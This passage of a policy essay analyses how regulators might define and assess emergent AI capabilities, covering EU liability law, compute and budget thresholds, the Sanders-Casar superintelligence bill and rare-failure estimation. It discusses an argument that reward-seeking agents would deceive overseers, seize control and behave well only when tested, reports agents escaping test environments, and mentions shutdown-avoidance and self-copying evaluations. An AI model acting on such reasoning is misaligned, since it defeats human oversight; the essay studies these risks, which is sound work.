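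Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary limits it for medicines that people use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead to forum shopping, in which claimants sue wherever the law suits them best.

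Many countries were far from ready in the months before the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had put the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, that had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Directives generally bind companies only through national law, so people in the late countries may have to rely on older rules at first.

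### What liability can do for AI

Liability has an advantage over both of the American schemes because no official needs to predict the danger or pick the dangerous company. Injured people bring the cases, so the system can cope with thousands of developers, including those below any compute threshold. Developers also have a reason to look for dangers that legislators haven't listed, since a court can hold them liable for those too.

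But the directive covers a narrow range of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A bank that lost $1.5 billion to the typing trick would have no claim. If the attack also wiped a customer's private files, the customer might have a claim against the developer, and the thief's role would not reduce the developer's liability. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

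A kettle maker can estimate its likely claims from decades of burns and fires, and buy insurance priced accordingly. An AI developer has no such record for catastrophic harm, a difficulty that insurers also face with terrorism. The developer's assets also limit what it can pay. A company worth $50 billion would be bankrupt after paying half of a $100 billion claim, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

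## How could a regulator define a capacity for emergence?

Legislators who want to require extra testing of some AI models, or forbid building them, have to decide beforehand which models are likely to surprise their makers. Liability law avoids this problem because courts apply it after an accident. Legislators could regulate a "capacity for emergence", meaning how likely a model or its developer is to produce capabilities that nobody predicted. Officials would then not have to name the capabilities in advance. But nobody can measure this capacity directly, so a definition has to rely on a proxy, such as the size of a training run or a list of warning signs.

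### Emergence as a legal category

Lawyers were discussing emergence before today's language models existed. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo identified three features of robots that would create problems for the law. They have bodies and can do physical harm (embodiment), people treat them as if alive (social valence), and they do useful things in ways their designers did not plan (emergence). The abstract of his 2014 draft, which Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) reproduces, describes robots as accomplishing tasks "in ways that cannot be anticipated in advance".

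One of Calo's examples is a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. Its tests show that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in a closed garage, and the fumes kill the family. The manufacturer had surely considered crashes, but not this danger. In *The Law and the Robot*, an interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Calo explained that the law tends to assume people can foresee the consequences of what they do. If they can't, someone may be injured and nobody held responsible.

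In his reply, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School agreed that such systems can behave unpredictably, but he didn't think lawyers should look for a technology's essential characteristics. People keep finding new uses for a technology, so a feature that seems essential today may only reflect how they happen to use it. He saw the problem as how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

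Calo's category works reasonably well for deciding who should pay after an accident, when a court can ask whether the behaviour was foreseeable. But a regulator has to compare models before anything happens, so it needs to know how much emergence to expect from each. Balkin's objection is a serious problem here because, if new capabilities depend partly on what people connect to a model and how long they let it run, a regulator can't determine its capacity for emergence by examining the model alone.

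### What a definition has to do

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the rules largely agree on what developers should do, such as assess risks and publish their safety plans, but differ on what to govern.

A usable definition has to establish whether a model is covered in time for the developer to comply. If the rule governs building a model rather than just releasing it, that has to happen before training is over. The definition should also be hard to game and exclude most harmless models without missing many dangerous ones. A company's lawyer and a government official should normally reach the same answer from the same facts, especially if a mistake could lead to a prison sentence.

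Three hypothetical models show how the candidates differ:

- A very large new model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research.
- A small efficient model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is nearly as capable as the best models, partly because it learned from a larger model's answers. Its developer spends $200 million a year.
- An old model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years ago. A start-up with twelve employees has now given it a tool for running code and 40 times as many tokens for each task.

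### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and officials can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. According to Caputo (2025), compute suited regulators because it let them see which companies were scaling up, use scaling laws to guess roughly what kind of advance was coming, and keep the burden on large companies that could bear it.

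The trouble is that developers keep finding cheaper ways to train. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After t years, a model that once needed C₀ needs only

C₀ / 3^t

A model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train this year would need about 7 × 10²⁴ next year and 2 × 10²⁴ the year after. An equally capable model would therefore fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year.

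Whether to lower the threshold in response depends on its purpose. If legislators are worried about a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, they should lower it as training requires less compute, because a model trained with less compute can be just as dangerous. If they are worried about surprises, they should probably raise it, because new capabilities are most likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute, and the capabilities of last year's best model are no longer surprising. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, which may be why people disagree about whether 10²⁵ operations is too high or too low.

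Computing power spent when a model is used is a separate problem. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. If the old model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 13 trillion tokens, training took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AISI uses budgets of 2.5 million and 100 million tokens per task in its hacking tests. At the larger budget, one task takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 400,000 of the training compute. Raising the budget from the smaller to the larger could turn a failed attack into a successful one, but adding the extra compute to the official total would barely change it. If a law instead added up the compute for every task by every user, it would be measuring how much people use the model.

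Caputo warned in early 2025 that pre-training was ceasing to be the main source of progress, with serious consequences for rules that depend on it. Developers could also game how compute is counted. A law has to settle, for instance, whether a small model's total includes the compute that someone else spent on the larger model it learned from. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such questions. Their aims include preventing gaming and avoiding discouraging safety work. If extra training to make a model safer counted towards the threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to skip that training.

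### Scores on a general index

A regulator could measure ability instead of resources, for example by covering every model that scores within 3 points of the best on a broad index like Epoch AI's. When GPT-6 Astra led with 166, the cut-off would have been 163, so Claude Fable 5.1, at 164, would also have qualified. The margin allows for errors in the tests. The cut-off rises as models improve, and this definition covers small, efficient models that the compute threshold misses.

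A developer learns the score only after training, so an index can't support a rule about what to build. The score also depends on the tools and time a model gets, so a developer that wanted to avoid the rule could limit both and submit a low score. The regulator would need to run the tests itself or pay an independent tester.

A more basic problem is the idea of a single score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating AI intelligence as one linear quantity. We can't infer broad ability from an excellent result on one type of task, or rule it out because a system fails at seemingly obvious ones. If an index is a plain average of ten subjects, a model that scores 150 in nine and 190 in hacking averages 154, so a cut-off of 163 would miss it even if it were the best hacker in the world. The regulator could instead cover any model that leads in at least one subject,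 but with enough subjects nearly every decent model would qualify.

### Annex XIII and the capacity to learn

When the European Commission designates a model individually, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output (such as biological sequences), and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

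Another criterion in Annex XIII is the closest the Act comes to defining a capacity for emergence. It covers test results, including how many tasks a model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use. Unlike the compute threshold, this criterion gives the Commission a reason to look at an old model that has been given new tools.

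The annex doesn't explain how to measure the ability to learn, but a tester could invent tasks that can't have been in the training data, such as translating into a made-up language, and count how many examples a model needs before it gets 80 per cent of its answers right. If last year's model needed 500 examples and this year's needs 5, users will probably get the new one to do many things its developer never tried. That would be useful to know before release, but it wouldn't show whether any of those things were dangerous, since a model that quickly learns a made-up language may be no better than the old one at making a virus.

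The number of users is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it affects how soon someone discovers its capabilities, because ten thousand businesses will try far more uses than a test team can.

Because the Commission weighs these criteria case by case, a developer can't easily design a model to stay just outside them, but it also can't be sure whether its model will be designated. That uncertainty is tolerable when designation leads to risk assessments and reports, but it would be much less so if designation made the model illegal.

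### The developer's research budget

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. The obvious trigger is how much a company spends on AI research each year. A legislature could, for example, set the threshold at $1 billion.

Companies know their budgets before training begins, and auditors can check them. The duties would cover everything the company does, including models it never releases and new methods that compute totals don't reflect. A budget trigger applies whether progress comes from pre-training, post-training or longer running times. A company that runs hundreds of experiments a year is likely to get unexpected results in any of these areas, so its budget is a fairly sensible proxy for its capacity for emergence.

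Research spending is a poor guide to where a capability will spread. If the cost of reproducing a result falls by two-thirds each year, a $1 billion research programme costs $37 million to repeat three years later. A rule based on spending would miss both the small efficient model and the old model. A company could also try to stay under the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries or recording it as ordinary engineering. The law would therefore have to count spending across a whole corporate group and define AI research carefully. Otherwise it might cover a carmaker that spends $2 billion on driverless cars and miss a more capable competitor.

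Bommasani and colleagues were sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as its number of employees. A research budget is more closely related to the risk than headcount is. It also seems better than the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53, which would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, however advanced its models are.

### The gap between forecast and result

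None of these definitions measures surprise. A definition that did would compare a developer's forecasts with its results. This example is included for comparison, and no legislator has proposed it.

Before training, the developer would give the regulator a forecast for each of a set of tasks, with a standard error to show how uncertain it was. After training, an independent tester would measure the scores. The surprise on each task is

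z = (y − f) / s

where y is the measured score, f is the forecast and s is the stated standard error. A large z means that the model did much better than its developer expected.

In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the developer forecast a success rate of 36 per cent and the true rate was 54 per cent. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, z is 3.6, which is a big surprise. If the developer had stated a standard error of 10 points, z would be only 1.8. A developer could avoid the rule by stating a large standard error, or by forecasting improbably high scores. The regulator would have to limit the standard error, or make its own forecasts from the developer's smaller models.

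The regulator would also have to allow for random variation. If it tests 100 independent tasks and investigates whenever z is above 2 on any of them, it has a 90 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even when every forecast is sound. Raising the limit to 3.3 cuts this to about 5 per cent but makes the regulator more likely to miss smaller surprises.

A bigger weakness is that the definition measures surprise rather than danger. One model might greatly exceed its forecasts at writing sonnets, while another becomes extremely good at hacking exactly as forecast. The definition would cover only the first. It would also miss the trick with the sound of typing, as any forecast would. Still, a company whose forecasts are often far too low has shown that it doesn't understand its own models well, which is a good reason to test its next one more thoroughly.

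### Agents that may be impossible to test

All the definitions that depend on test results assume that testing is safe and informative. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (*Science*, April 2024), argues that both assumptions are false for some systems.

Their concern is with "long-term planning agents". Such an agent is designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main examples are agents that developers train by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long time. The argument has four steps:

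1. The agent tries to maximise its reward.
2. People control the reward and may at some point withhold it.
3. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has a reason to stop people from interfering, by deceiving them or by taking control away from them.
4. Testing probably won't reveal this. If the agent has no real chance to escape control during the test, it may recognise that and behave well. If it does have a real chance, the test may itself cause the disaster.

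Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would decide which capabilities are dangerous and estimate what resources an agent would need to acquire them. Developers would have to report on those resources, including existing models that could serve as a starting point.

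This ban would directly address capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, because it would depend on the agent's design and resources, which developers know before training. It would not require a demonstration, which its proposers most want to avoid.

The third step is the weakest, because training with rewards may not produce an agent that cares about the reward. A student who works for good marks may end up caring about chemistry, and wouldn't necessarily hack the school's computer to change a grade. The incidents of summer 2026 show that agents can break out of test environments, but not that they did so to secure a reward or escape human control. The fourth step seems stronger, because even someone who thinks most agents would be harmless should worry about a test that a dangerous agent could pass.

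"Long" also needs a number. In 2024 hardly any commercial product planned over more than a few minutes of work. By November 2026, according to METR, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. With a limit of one day, the ban could cover leading coding agents trained on such tasks, while a limit of one year might cover nothing until it was too late. A developer could also train a smaller model to imitate a long-term planner's answers. That model might produce much the same plans, even though nobody designed it to pursue a distant goal.

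### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines several of these ideas. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. It would permanently ban both. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

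Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they released about three weeks before the bill, was broader than the bill in one respect, because it covered systems that merely match human performance. It also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Covering modifiable systems is a sensible way to deal with latent capabilities, although people could argue at length about what counts as easy.

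The bill tries to define emergence in its rules on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them, including inside a company. They include the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

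Reason's main criticism is that the ban would cover today's models. In their own press release, the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which might or might not count as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that can automate research, regardless of how much faster the research becomes.

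The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop today's most advanced models, since they want to pause that work anyway. That position is consistent, but the list would then ban capabilities that models already have rather than anticipate new ones. It also fits badly with the plan for charters, because if the ban on precursor traits continued after the pause, a company could get a charter to build advanced AI and still be barred from building a model as good as this year's.

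The list is so broad because it doesn't specify how much of each trait a system must have. In the table below, the middle column shows how little might qualify, and the right-hand column suggests a narrower, testable version.

| Trait | A very broad reading | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Runs a routine experiment and writes up the result | Doubles the measured rate of progress at a laboratory |
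| Hacking | Finds a flaw in a short program | Completes a full simulated attack on a company network |
| Help with weapons design | Explains textbook chemistry | Makes novices much better at a key step than a search engine does |
| Deceiving humans | Bluffs in a card game | Hides a forbidden action from the people supervising it |
| Modifying its own functions | Edits its saved instructions | Retrains itself without permission |

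Even the narrower definitions would leave room for dispute, but a developer could find out whether its model met one, and a court could look at a test result.

The penalties make the wording matter more. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and "could lead to" is very vague. It could cover even the ability to read, since a system that can't read is unlikely to become superintelligent.

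The ban on possession also creates a bad incentive. A developer usually learns that a model has a dangerous trait by testing it. If the trait makes the model illegal, finding it shows that the company is already breaking the law, so its lawyers may prefer less thorough testing. The US pathogen policy handles this better by telling scientists to stop and report an unexpected result within 24 hours. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary assigned the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. Supervised removal suits an unintended capability better than a prison sentence does.

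Cappelletti quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, though he reports that it is unlikely to pass. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the bill's text was available, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary and supports a new AI agency, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Casar now talks of a much narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, where AI repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would need a definition of recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the present bill uses the term once and never defines it.

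An earlier Senate bill used similar traits to identify systems for testing. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a programme to assess systems that can work on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, or potentially modify themselves to escape human control. These descriptions are hardly more precise than those in the Sanders and Casar bill, but a company wrongly included would lose some time and money, not its model. Hawley's bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, defines deployment to cover only access outside the developer's custody, so a model that stays inside the company would not count as deployed.

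### Eight definitions and three models

A few more facts allow definite answers for the three hypothetical models. The best earlier model scored 166 on the index. The very large model scores 167, completes six of ten simulated attacks and does about as well as its developer forecast. Its developer trained it by reinforcement learning on month-long tasks. The small model scores 164, completes one attack in ten and beats its forecast by four standard errors. The old model scores 150. It completed no attacks when it was new, but completes one in ten with its new tools.

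| Definition | When the answer is known | Very large new model | Small efficient model | Old model with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Index score within 3 points of the best | After training | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Annex XIII criteria | Partly before training | Covered | If the Commission designates it | If the Commission designates it |
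| AI research budget above $1 billion | Before training | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Results more than 3.3 standard errors above forecast | After training | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, as nobody made a forecast |
| Capable long-term planning agent | Before training | Covered, if a month counts as long | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Any trait on the Sanders and Casar list | After testing | Covered | Covered | Covered |
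| Completes a full simulated attack | After testing | Covered | Covered | Covered, if someone tests it again |

The definitions that can be applied before training cover the large model but generally not the other two. The measure of surprise does not cover the most capable of the three, because its developer correctly predicted its abilities.

The old model is the hardest to cover. Its developer may have moved on, and the start-up that added the tools may not think of itself as an AI developer. Only the two trait-based definitions certainly cover the model, and in practice they do so only if somebody has a reason to run the tests again. A law could require a new test when a company gives a model much better tools or a much larger computing budget, at least for the riskiest uses. Applying this to every start-up would be expensive, so the law might instead place the duty on the companies that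 sell access to models, which can see how much computing power each customer uses. That wouldn't work for open-weight models running on the start-up's own computers.

### Which definitions could support a ban

When the consequence is a test or a report, a regulator can combine definitions and cover any model that meets at least one. Research budgets and training compute would identify the developers to watch before training, and index scores, Annex XIII and forecasting errors would add models that turned out better than expected. Some harmless models would be inspected unnecessarily, but that is a fairly minor drawback compared with missing a small, efficient model that is dangerous.

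A prohibition needs a definition that people can apply before they act, and a reason to believe that the models it covers are dangerous. The clearest definition is a threshold for training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the scale of training while preserving access to current, safe applications. The treaty would also stop some AI research, presumably because better methods would otherwise let developers reach the same capabilities under the limit. Officials could enforce a cap on compute, but it would forbid harmless models along with dangerous ones. The cap makes sense only to someone who already thinks the next generation of models is too dangerous to build. In Europe, a court applying the reasoning of the Pfizer case would want evidence for that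 belief.

Regulators would have better evidence for a rule about a narrow trait. For example, a law could forbid a company to release a model that completes a full simulated attack until the company has working safeguards. The test that triggers the ban would also show the danger. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, supports precise thresholds by arguing that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors of a disaster. The comparison is helpful, but AI capabilities are harder to measure than uranium enrichment, and a model can become more capable when it is given more time to think. A limit on an AI trait would therefore need regular retesting and a safety margin.

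A narrow trait can't easily support a ban on building a model, because nobody knows whether a model has the trait until it has been built. Cohen and his co-authors' definition could support one if regulators put numbers on the planning period and the resources, and if researchers found better evidence that such agents resist control. The forecasting gap and the ability to learn new tasks come closest to measuring a capacity for emergence, but neither could justify a ban by itself, since a model's unexpected capabilities may all be harmless.

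## How can a risk that nobody has observed be assessed?

After deciding which models to watch, a regulator still has to judge how likely a serious harm is and how bad it would be. If a capability has not appeared, the regulator has no past cases to count and no agreed list of what could go wrong. Testing only partly makes up for this, because tests mostly detect what the testers were looking for.

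*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each stage of managing these risks, from planning to mitigation. Some problems persist because experts disagree about the science, and others because companies don't do what everyone agrees they should. Events that have no precedent are instead hard to identify because the methods of older industries don't fit. Public databases of AI incidents are of limited help, because many rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity, and none can include a kind of incident that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions, because they think people closer to each problem are better placed to find them.

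### What a clean test can show

Suppose a company tries 3,000 prompts on its model, picked at random from the kind that users send, and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials this upper bound is about 0.1 per cent. If people then use the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. The true number could also be zero, and the company can't tell from the test which it is.

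| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Dangerous answers in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To be confident of no more than about one dangerous answer, the company would have to run three times as many trials as there will be uses.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and reworded each one 100 times, and the rewordings made no difference, they effectively ran 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice over months of separate chats. Testers who grade one reply at a time could read millions of replies without ever testing for a harm that builds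 up like this.

The bound also depends on graders recognising dangerous answers. If they notice only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so graders who miss half of them double it to 0.2 per cent. If d is zero, there is no bound. A team that checks only for exploit code has a d of zero for the trick with the sound of typing, so even a million clean trials would give it no evidence about that trick.

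The bound also holds only under the conditions of the test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that later users may have more computing power, more attempts or better tools than the testers had.

### Forecasting rare answers

A clean test result doesn't show how likely a failure is, because a prompt that the model refuses in all ten attempts may still work once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt works its elicitation probability. They can often calculate it without a million attempts, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer gives the probability of that answer.

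They found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, then roughly

−log Q(n) = c / n^k

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the made-up example below, the company has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
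|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

If the company had tried each of its 1,000 test prompts once, it would probably have seen no dangerous answers. But among 100,000 prompts, one would give a dangerous answer once in 60 attempts, and a user who repeated it 100 times would have an 81 per cent chance of getting that answer. Small probabilities also add up across prompts. A million different prompts, each with a one in a million chance, have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

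To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, though mostly for tiny probabilities.

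They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. This time they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for its product. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not tell us much about what it would do with real tools.

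This is the best available answer to the problem of 10,000 hidden failures, but it has three limits. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas a popular service handles billions a day. They assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to write prompts that don't. They also had to specify the bad answer before they could calculate its probability.

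Newer work mostly reduces the number of samples the measurement needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling from that, and correcting for the difference between the two. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and the real model gives it once in 10,000, each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of one. 500 samples are then enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model and devotes more of the sampling to partly finished answers that seem to be heading towards the harmful result.

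A low estimate can also mean that the method failed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that plain sampling is impractical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods instead search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, but for the rarest behaviours they often find none and give an estimate of zero. A regulator should therefore check how an estimate of zero was produced before treating it as evidence that the risk is low.

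### Testing without a checklist

Testers can also explore a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. They give it unusual inputs and tools, follow up on anything odd and record what they find. The EU's Code of Practice asks for some of this, but only for risks that the developer has identified.

Because the testers didn't choose their inputs at random, their results list surprising behaviours but can't show how often those behaviours occur. If the list is empty, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have thought of the right inputs. Automating the search helps only partly. Jones and colleagues note that an automated search for bad behaviour may find cases too rare to come up in practice, and may miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of input.

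Outsiders are valuable for this work because they don't share the company's assumptions. However, Ziosi and colleagues report that many supposedly external assessments are hybrids, in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to block publication. If the company with the coding model lets an outside tester test only coding, it loses most of the benefit of hiring her. Testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access, but developers worry that such access could lead to leaks or theft.

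### Writing scenarios and asking experts

Engineers have methods for thinking of accidents that haven't happened. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system, asking, for example, what would happen if a pipe carried no coolant, or too much. A related technique uses "what if" questions. Someone who asked "what if a user gave the model sound instead of code?" would be close to discovering the typing trick. But engineers developed many of these methods for systems with clear boundaries, and nobody can check every input and use of a general-purpose model.

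A company can roughly estimate how many dangers its scenario writers have missed by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams make separate lists of possible dangers. If one team lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so they have missed about ten. This figure is probably too low, because teams with similar backgrounds think of similar dangers and overlook the rest.

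Experts can estimate probabilities for dangers that are on the list. Commonly, a scenario is broken into steps, and each expert separately estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones succeed. The experts then compare reasons and revise their estimates, which are combined. Suppose they divide the attack that spreads from bank to bank into four steps and give them chances of 50, 40, 50 and 20 per cent. The whole attack then has a 2 per cent chance. If the true chance of each step is one and a half times as high, the attack has about a 10 per cent chance. Moderate errors in the same direction therefore make a large difference, and experts who have read the same papers may well make such errors.

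Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework of this kind that researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. It starts from how often an attack would succeed without AI and uses test scores as evidence of how much AI helps at each step. This at least shows people which step they disagree about. The experts' estimates are hard to check because the attack hasn't happened. A regulator could also ask the experts to predict things it can soon check, such as next year's test scores, but forecasters have a mixed record on those. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single number can look more precise than it is. In the example, the experts would do better to publish "2 to 10 per cent" than "2 per cent".

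### Dark Speculation

Scenario writers seldom put a cost on their stories, and insurers seldom estimate losses from events they have no data on. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, proposes combining scenario writing with loss estimation. It divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Carpenter and his co-authors want people to imagine more of the unknown catastrophes before they happen.

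Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that really happen.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events.
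5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It starts again with another story.

The mathematics comes from insurance. A given type of catastrophe strikes at random, λ times a year on average, and costs ξ each time on average, so the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who relies on history has only a chance π of taking an imagined catastrophe into account. On average she therefore leaves out

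(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If an event happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. With π at 25 per cent, she leaves out $150 million of it.

The result is weaker than it sounds because Carpenter and colleagues measure her error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true expected loss. If the event really happens once in 2,000 years, the true expected loss is $20 million. The underwriters are then wrong by $180 million, while an analyst who ignored the event is wrong by only $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no "reality check" on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that these average out to zero, which nobody can check.

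Carpenter and colleagues' main example is a scenario that the US Treasury sent to insurers. A car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium, which the wind carries northeast. The Treasury specified the bomb's size and the wind speed so that insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected. Carpenter and colleagues then write a similar scenario about AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

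A story this detailed shows where somebody could have stopped the attack. In the subway example, a system that flagged the terrorist's request could prompt the security services to check laboratories for the ingredients. Finding these points may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it helps even if the underwriters' figures are badly wrong.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is also a sensible protection against exaggeration, since the underwriters can give a lurid story a very low probability. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the separation doesn't help. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the process could then wrongly persuade a regulator to ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds, when a single story strongly affects the overall estimate.

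The model treats catastrophes as independent, though one attack often leads to others. A hostile AI system might also read the published stories and choose something that isn't in them, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private. However many stories people write, the estimate leaves out anything nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have done a lot of this work may become overconfident about what is left.

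### The Treasury's hypothetical attacks

The Atlanta story is part of an exercise that the US government already runs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government and insurers share the cost of very large terrorist attacks. In a yearly "data call", the Treasury collects data from the insurers and asks what an imaginary attack would cost them. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the scenario is new each year.

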